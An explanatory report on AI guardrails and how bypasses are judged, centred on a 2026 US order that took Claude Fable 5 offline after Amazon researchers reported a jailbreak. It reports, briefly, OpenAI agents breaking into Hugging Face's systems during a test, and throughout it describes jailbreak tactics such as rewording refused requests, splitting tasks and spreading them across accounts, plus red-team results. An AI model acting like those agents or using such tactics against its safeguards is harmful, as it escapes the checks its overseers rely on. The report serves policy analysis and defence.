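# Government objections to AI safeguards: whether guardrails can be bypassed and how regulators judge it

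## What safeguards are and what counts as getting past them

AI safeguards, or guardrails, are the measures developers put on an AI model to keep it from helping people do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making weapons. Some are built into the model, which is trained to refuse certain requests. Others work outside it, such as software that screens conversations, rules about who may have an account, and staff who review the records afterwards. People have found ways around these measures since the first chatbots, and governments have begun to act on those findings. In June 2026 a reported bypass led the US Commerce Department to issue an order that took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline.

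Hardly anyone in these disputes thinks safeguards are perfect. No current generative AI system is immune to misuse, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The AI developer Anthropic similarly says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. So a report that someone got past a safeguard settles very little by itself. The disputes are about which safeguard it was, how much work it took to get past it and what the model then produced.

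### The layers of protection

The first safeguard on a commercial model is its own training. After the model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it again on examples of requests it should decline, and reward it for answers preferred by human raters or by other AI systems applying written principles. This works well for plain requests from ordinary users. But *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges that such training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A model that declines a direct question may answer it once someone has reworded it, split it into steps or put it in a different setting. This happens because the model estimates the line between refusing and answering from examples, and no such estimate is right everywhere, according to *Governing Jailbreak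 Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Training can still raise refusal rates considerably. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The next safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Some classifiers read the text, while others, called probes, use the main model's internal computations, which takes less computation. A classifier can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it, and an attacker has to get the same piece of text past both systems. The Frontier Model Forum says classifiers can miss a harmful task that somebody has divided into innocent-looking pieces or spread over several accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points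 out that developers may build a monitor for one category of misuse, such as biology, and leave other categories much easier to reach.

A harder problem for classifiers is that much dangerous work looks exactly like honest work. Security professionals break into systems for a living, with the owner's permission. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign (such as debugging). Anthropic says that whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and on whose authority. A classifier has only the text to work from, and the text often doesn't include that information. Developers can therefore set the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin. The drawback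 is more false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

Account and identity checks are meant to supply the missing context. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders to follow. It also has the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. Such checks can keep out strangers with no good reason for access, but they are weaker against someone who opens many accounts or gets in through a trusted organisation with poor security. Verifying a person's identity also doesn't establish what they intend to do.

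The remaining layer works after the model has answered, so it can't take the answer back. Developers keep logs, search them for patterns, send doubtful cases to human reviewers and suspend accounts. These checks may reveal a task that someone spread over many conversations. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slower, and users lose some privacy.

Engineers use the term defence in depth for combining several imperfect safeguards so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get through. Real misses are probably related, since wording that disguises a request from the model may also disguise it from the classifier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the research, finds that layering may be necessary but that evidence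 on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited. Most layers do not protect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users who run the model themselves can disable the classifiers and cheaply remove the refusals.

### Four claims that share one word

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. People use the word for at least four different findings.

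Suppose a society of magicians runs a public chatbot. It will discuss the history of conjuring, but the society has trained it never to explain how a trick works. A user then asks an oddly worded question about a vanishing coin trick, and the chatbot doesn't refuse.

An answer shows only that the user avoided a refusal once. That could be luck, since these systems' answers vary from one try to the next. The answer could also be useless. For example, "the coin vanishes through long practice" is not a refusal, but it doesn't reveal how the trick works.

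Suppose the same odd wording also gets answers about card tricks, escapes and levitation. Because it works on many requests, it is called a universal jailbreak. If it worked only for the coin, it would be a narrow one. Definitions of "universal" vary. The UK AI Security Institute counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to a given model; CNAS looks for success across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields; and Anthropic describes it as unblocking an entire class of harmful behaviours. A developer who says nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore needs to define the term.

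A technique can bypass a safeguard without unlocking a dangerous ability. For the magicians, the danger is an explanation good enough for a stranger to perform the act. The chatbot might discuss every trick but get the methods wrong. Or the user might only have reached the safety margin. For example, if the society also blocks questions about where to buy playing cards as a precaution, a user who persuades the chatbot to name a shop has bypassed a safeguard but learned no secret. Anthropic calls this kind of bypass minor.

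The harm from a bypass also depends on uplift, or capability gain, which is what the bypass gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. If a children's book in the library explains the vanishing coin, a complete and correct answer from the chatbot gives the user nothing new. But the loss is serious if the answer reveals the secret of a finale that a living performer has never explained to anyone.

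These claims can't be ranked so that each one implies the one before it. A wording that gets the model to explain four hundred tricks is universal but adds nothing if they are all in the children's book, while one that works only on the secret finale is narrow but does real damage. The claims also need different evidence. One transcript proves that a refusal was avoided, but showing breadth takes a varied batch of requests, showing danger takes an expert who can tell whether the answer is right, and showing uplift takes a comparison with other tools. In the Fable 5 dispute, the parties often answered a claim of one kind with evidence about another.

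### What the measures count

The most common figure in published tests is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it normally gives the share of forbidden requests for which at least one attempt worked, rather than the share of all attempts that worked, so it depends heavily on the number of attempts. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 tries give about 60%, and 392 tries give 98%. The figure 392 comes from a real comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, while its rival scored 31% with only one.

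Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 forbidden requests, without any disguise, to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. They sampled fifty answers to each request with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of seventeen elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The other weak point is the judge, the person or, more often, the program that decides whether an answer counts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. An attack that relied on translation succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when another language model graded whether the answers were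 specific and convincing. For one of the models, they read the final answers and found that 31 of the 50 just translated the question back into English. The models are old, so these numbers don't show how current products would perform, but the gap between the judges is a reason to be cautious about any headline percentage.

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still give a misleading comparison of them. The success rate it reports averages T × a + F × (1 − a), where a is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes the judge recognises and F is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe systems, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because T and F differ between the systems, the judge reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

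The choice of requests can also distort the figure. In one well-known test set, the same researchers looked at ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule, so a model that answers those two has not failed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of classifiers for Google's models, uses a stricter design. It counts an attack as successful only if it escapes the monitor and the answer is harmful when judged against the original, undisguised request.

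Some testers instead report how long a skilled attacker needs to find a technique that works. In two tests of biological safeguards, on models released six months apart, the UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes for one and over seven hours for the other. This measure comes closer to telling defenders how much effort an attack takes. But the time depends on who the expert is and what is already public, and the ten-minute case used a known weakness. It also varies with the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Times from different tests are not always comparable either. After a hurried trial of Fable 5 in an unfamiliar setting, the institute warned, in a statement quoted by SC Media, against treating the time it had spent as a measure of relative robustness.

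Breadth is the number of distinct requests or tasks that one technique unlocks. It doesn't measure how bad each of them is, or what CNAS calls depth. Depth is whether the technique works only for a single question and answer or keeps working through a long job in which the model uses tools and takes many steps.

Uplift is the measure closest to actual harm, but it is the hardest to pin down because the baseline changes. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been grave, but the same output today would not help an attacker because every scanner detects the flaw. Uplift also depends on who receives the help. The UK institute found that non-experts using AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus,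 compared with people using the internet alone. A specialist might have gained far less. Including rival models in the baseline creates another problem, because if they all leak the same information, each developer can truthfully say that its own leak makes no difference.

A developer could improve each of these figures by blocking every request, so they should be reported with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research institute GovAI, recommends that developers publish this rate with their robustness results. However, the rate shows little about which users are affected. Errors that would only irritate people if spread over all users, at a rate of half a percent, would create a security problem if the same number fell on the people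 who defend hospital networks.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Many alarming results come from capability tests, in which the developer deliberately removes some or all of the safeguards to measure what the model could do without them. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran its cyber capability tests with the wider access it plans to give vetted defenders, not the default settings the public gets. The score is a good reason to want strong safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

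In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the production safeguards were down at the time as part of the testing procedure, so nobody had bypassed them. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards would have prevented the break-in. This is plausible, but it is the company's own reconstruction.

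Some cases fall in between. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from attacks on the main model without its production classifiers, and the company notes that they measure only one layer. A failure in these tests may therefore never reach a user, and a success doesn't show that the rest of the system works. GovAI finds that evaluations still focus on the model and largely neglect access controls and later monitoring, and that one model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Testers also often get more freedom than a criminal would. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers giving them higher usage limits or even the model's parameters as a precaution. A bypass under those conditions is a real weakness, but an outsider would probably need more time to achieve it.

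Estimating risk requires knowing both what a model can do and how hard it is for the wrong person to get it to do that. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore treats the two as separate lines of work.

### The government bodies involved

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, do this testing. They have expertise but little power to compel companies. They examine models with the developers' cooperation, attack the safeguards and report what they find, but neither can itself order a company to withdraw a model.

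Commerce can do something close to that through its export control powers. It can immediately bar a company from giving foreign nationals access to a technology, whether they are inside or outside the country. According to CNAS, Commerce had never used those powers to restrict an AI model before the Fable 5 order.

An auditor such as GAO can investigate, run its own tests, publish the results and make recommendations to Congress and federal agencies, but it cannot force a private company to change anything. Online safety regulators such as Britain's Ofcom have that power. Ofcom enforces a statute on illegal and harmful material, and it can demand information, fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service. Its duties concern how a service affects its users, so a bypass that exists only in a laboratory matters less to Ofcom than a crude one that thousands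 of users have already found.

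## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. By that night, Anthropic had switched both off for every customer. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials treated the bypass as a threat to national security, while Anthropic thought the finding was minor, and the two sides never publicly agreed on how serious it was. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier.

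### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that they have different names because their safeguards differ. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers for subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

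Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the models, describes two checks on cyber requests. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which takes the probe's result into account to determine whether to block the conversation.

These classifiers block access to powerful cyber abilities. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so a real attack would be harder. UK AISI also tested the model and judged that it could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would have these abilities, so officials had good reason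 to take a reported bypass seriously.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of that week, based on conversations with more than half a dozen people on various sides. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass while stress-testing the new model, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger of cyberattacks on the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said that the cyber abilities of all frontier models worried him.

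At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. It is unclear what they had found. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official said the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone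 abroad or to a foreign national anywhere. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it shut out Americans as well. Under US export rules, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States. This is called a deemed export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by disconnecting everyone. The ban also covered the company's own foreign employees and, on its face, the British testers at UK AISI, who were still attacking Fable 5's safeguards when the model went on sale.

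The order probably had other reasons besides the bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the cyber safeguards lifted and so had nothing to bypass. And if Anthropic had been able to enforce a ban by nationality, Americans could still have used Amazon's technique. The order may have taken that form because export law is about foreigners, but officials had also been worrying about who had access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier. The White House said it had learned that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had the model. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a source who said the order itself was partly a response to suspicions about a China-linked group.

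Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Officials have denied that this dispute played any part in the order.

### What officials asked Anthropic to do

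Most of the government's public case comes from David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and used to be the administration's AI and crypto czar. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the account he posted on X on 13 June. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei declined. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious.

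The charge of inconsistency has some merit, since Anthropic had spent two months telling people that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. But the post is weaker evidence of what happened on the calls than it looks. Sacks presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so he was relaying other people's accounts.

Unnamed officials give a similar account. One accused the company of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Senior officials called the controls a last resort, and Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune's *How a warning from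 Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official said the company had told them he was at a wellness retreat. The Anthropic source said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

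Accounts of the negotiations that followed describe a much stricter demand. Herrera and Nolan, relying on other press reports, write that officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. According to AInauten's short news summary, *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, WIRED reported that the administration wanted Fable 5 kept offline unless Anthropic could show that its guardrails met this standard. Neither account attributes the demand to a named official.

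The milder version is therefore better supported, at least for 12 June. Sacks gave it on the record, and several anonymous officials agree with him. The stricter demand may also have been real, perhaps as an opening position in the talks, but there is less evidence for it. The outcome also counts against it, because the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked only this one technique. That same day, the company publicly repeated that probably no model could be made fully robust.

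The distinction may have made little practical difference that day. Nobody can train and check a new classifier in 90 minutes, and Anthropic's replacement was ready 18 days later. If the company's account of the deadline is right, it could have complied with an instruction to fix the bypass or withdraw the model only by withdrawing it.

### What Amazon's researchers had found

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and its results unremarkable. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the company was guessing which report had prompted the order.

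Katie Moussouris gives the fullest public description of that report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She runs the security company and sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. They gave the code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus and asked for a security review, which Fable 5 refused to do. They then asked the models to repair the code, and Fable 5 did so. The researchers took several more manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

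Moussouris argues that this wasn't a bypass. Programmers need a model that can repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and check it, and she calls this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defence. She also argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because preventing a model from finding flaws would also prevent it from repairing them.

The same fact can be used against her argument. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could follow the same process to learn where a program is weak. The test scripts could also help an attacker, because a script that checks whether a repair has closed a security hole usually has to try to exploit it, and so may closely resemble an attack. Fable 5 had also refused the first request, then done much of the same work when it was described differently. The researchers did get past a safeguard in the plain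 sense, although that doesn't show that they reached anything dangerous.

Anthropic's first statement made the report sound a little less serious than it was. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how a vulnerability could be exploited. This may be the same material as Moussouris's test scripts, but her article doesn't mention an exploit. The first statement also described the flaws as previously known. That was true of the published flaws, but only the people who planted the others knew about them, so Fable 5 had to find those and couldn't have memorised them from its training data.

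Anthropic then tested how much the bypass had added, and found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, among them Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried on the single exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its small and cheap model. This is the strongest evidence on Anthropic's side because it deals directly with uplift. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, and both Amazon and the government had it. The result also means that the original block had achieved very little for these particular flaws, because if Fable 5 had refused, it would have handed the request to Opus 4.8, which could find them too.

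Fox Business reported, by contrast, that the workaround had opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, Mythos. Nothing in the public descriptions of Amazon's report supports that. Mythos stands out because it can find several flaws and chain them into a complete attack on its own. Kahn notes that the technique, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock this ability. The government may have had other evidence. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher who claimed a jailbreak, and WIRED reported, according to AInauten's summary, that the National Security Agency had found ways to disable some of the safeguards. Officials have not published any of this, so outsiders cannot check whether it was worse than what Amazon found.

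Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, addressed an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The "Free Fable" letter, as it became known, soon had about 100 signatures, including some from people at Google, Nvidia and Adobe. The signatories asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that defenders needed the best tools and that attackers could use something else.

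The number of signatures on the letter is weak evidence about Amazon's report, because Moussouris, who signed, says her colleagues hadn't read the report. The letter is better evidence of what working defenders knew about other models, since they were already using several to review code. That makes their claim that Fable 5's reviews were not unique credible. But they also wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at turning flaws into attacks, and Anthropic's own tests contradict this. On ExploitBench, which divides an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 measurable steps, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the steps with safeguards off, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. Some of the same executives had warned about the dangers of Mythos in April, as The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* points out.

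Anthropic also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no frontier developer could release a new model. That is probably true, since testers can find narrow jailbreaks in every safeguard the industry uses. It is less clear that the government was applying such a rule. A rule requiring developers to fix a reported bypass or withdraw the model would be strict, but developers could still release models if they had time to make the fix. An administration official also told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as threats, because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

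So the official judged the danger by what the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic judged it by the output that had got past them. The official's approach has some merit, because a small gap in a very capable model's safeguards may be the first sign of a larger one. But only more testing can show whether it is, and the government ordered the shutdown about a day after Jassy's call.

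### What the testers had achieved before the order

Some of that testing had already happened. Anthropic said on 12 June that outside and internal teams had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak and that no tester had yet found one. It had published the results in the system card three days earlier.

| Tester | What it attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
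| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier method | An attack on a Firefox flaw, plus some simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

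For comparison, the automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards. Fable 5 was clearly better protected than its predecessors. The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their totals suggest, because nearly all the attempts were on Opus 4.8, whose classifier system was similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and a real attacker might do both.

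UK AISI, which had the final version and was free to choose its methods, got furthest. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to tasks in which the model uses tools over many turns. The model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute called these results interim and was still modifying the attack, which it thought might yet succeed.

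Whether this is consistent with Anthropic's statement depends on what "universal" means. Anthropic's system card uses the word only for jailbreaks that unblock most or all cyber tasks at once, and UK AISI's attack had not reliably done that for long tasks. Under UK AISI's looser definition, a jailbreak only has to work on a range of malicious requests, so the attack on single questions might already have qualified. UK AISI does not call that attack universal in the passage Anthropic published. At launch, Anthropic said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far" and that UK AISI had made progress towards one. Three days later, under pressure, it left out both qualifications.

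Anthropic also wrote in its 12 June statement that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it were either entirely benign or minor findings that gave no uplift specific to Mythos. This is harder to defend, because UK AISI had told it about malicious steps in hacking tasks, which are plainly not benign. Weaker models may have been capable of these steps too, so the claim about uplift could still be correct, but the system card gives no comparison to settle this. UK AISI's finding would have given officials a better reason to doubt the safeguards than Amazon's report did, and Anthropic had published it itself. In the same document, Anthropic had also said it expected the classifiers to hold up for several days against top experts, but not forever.

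### The legal basis

The government did not publish its order, so outside lawyers had to infer its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department normally controls a technology through public rules, but the Act also lets it send one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular activity now needs a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, to stop sales to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. The Anthropic order was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

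Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), they say they understand that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses. They ask what facts showed an unacceptable risk of such use, and whether Commerce gave public notice and consulted other agencies, as the law requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

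Powers concerning weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence do not obviously apply to a commercial chatbot that repaired some faulty code. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Congress had never designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those people use only over the internet without receiving a copy. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech, which raises a First Amendment question. Bullock thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". No court tested that view before Commerce lifted the order.

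Anthropic had little time or information with which to contest the order. The company says it had 90 minutes' notice, while officials say it had most of a day. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, so the company could not answer the evidence point by point. There was also no published test for lifting the order, so the House members had to ask what criteria Commerce would use to rescind it or grant a licence, how long either would take, and which official would decide. They asked for a reply by 26 June.

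In its statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties two days before the order. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, made a similar complaint to CyberScoop about the lack of clear rules and consistent standards.

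The secrecy also meant that other developers could not tell how to avoid a similar order, except perhaps by staying on good terms with the White House. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime. Foreign governments lost access through no action of their own. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

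### The settlement

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington on the weekend after the order. Talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The version without cyber safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since these users were vetted and American.

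Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, but he didn't describe any test it had passed.

As the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a reworded version or an unrelated attack like the one UK AISI was developing.

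The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no number, so users can't weigh the extra blocking against the 99%. The fix is odd by Anthropic's own reasoning, because the company still maintained that the technique had only given access to routine defensive work, inside the safety margin, and so the new classifier mainly blocks things that Anthropic doesn't consider dangerous.

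Moussouris had predicted that a fix would hinder defenders, and she was right, although we can't tell how much it hinders them without a false positive rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She had also said that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, which was wrong if blocking it 99% of the time counts as a fix.

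CAISI's researchers examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, it applies to the safeguards in place when Commerce issued its order. CAISI is part of Commerce and would have been the natural body to ask before 12 June, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone did.

Anthropic also promised the government that designated agencies would get early access to any new model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security. They would also get early access to the model's safeguards, and Anthropic staff would help them test. The company will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share the safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them independently. It also promised dedicated research teams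 and computing power for joint work. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and opened a programme for outside researchers to report new jailbreaks.

These commitments address some of what went wrong in June. Under them, Anthropic should send a finding like Amazon's to government specialists, with a technical assessment, before the Treasury Secretary hears about it by phone. They do not require the government to explain its evidence or allow time for a repair. Anthropic asked for regulation that would bind all frontier developers equally, but in the meantime officials kept making arrangements with individual developers. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models that same month, reportedly at the government's request.

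## Research on whether a safeguard can be made unbreakable

According to press reports, officials in the Fable 5 talks asked for guardrails that nobody could bypass. Researchers have spent years trying to come close to that standard, and Anthropic's classifiers are one of the best-documented attempts. The company has paid outsiders to attack successive versions and published the results. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that people had attacked the latest version for about 1,700 hours, in 198,000 attempts, without finding a universal jailbreak.

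### The classifiers and the people paid to break them

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemistry, for example, allow an explanation of household chemicals but not help with purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training then wrote examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. When a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

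Sharma and colleagues put a prototype classifier in front of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited 405 people to attack it, of whom 183 actively took part. The attackers had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got all ten answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody succeeded in more than 3,000 hours of work, by the researchers' estimate. One apparent success was caused by a software bug that let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged the answer. It is fair not to count this against the classifier, but a real attacker would still have had the text.

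The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version refused fewer, and in an automated test it cut the success rate of 10,000 attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7%.

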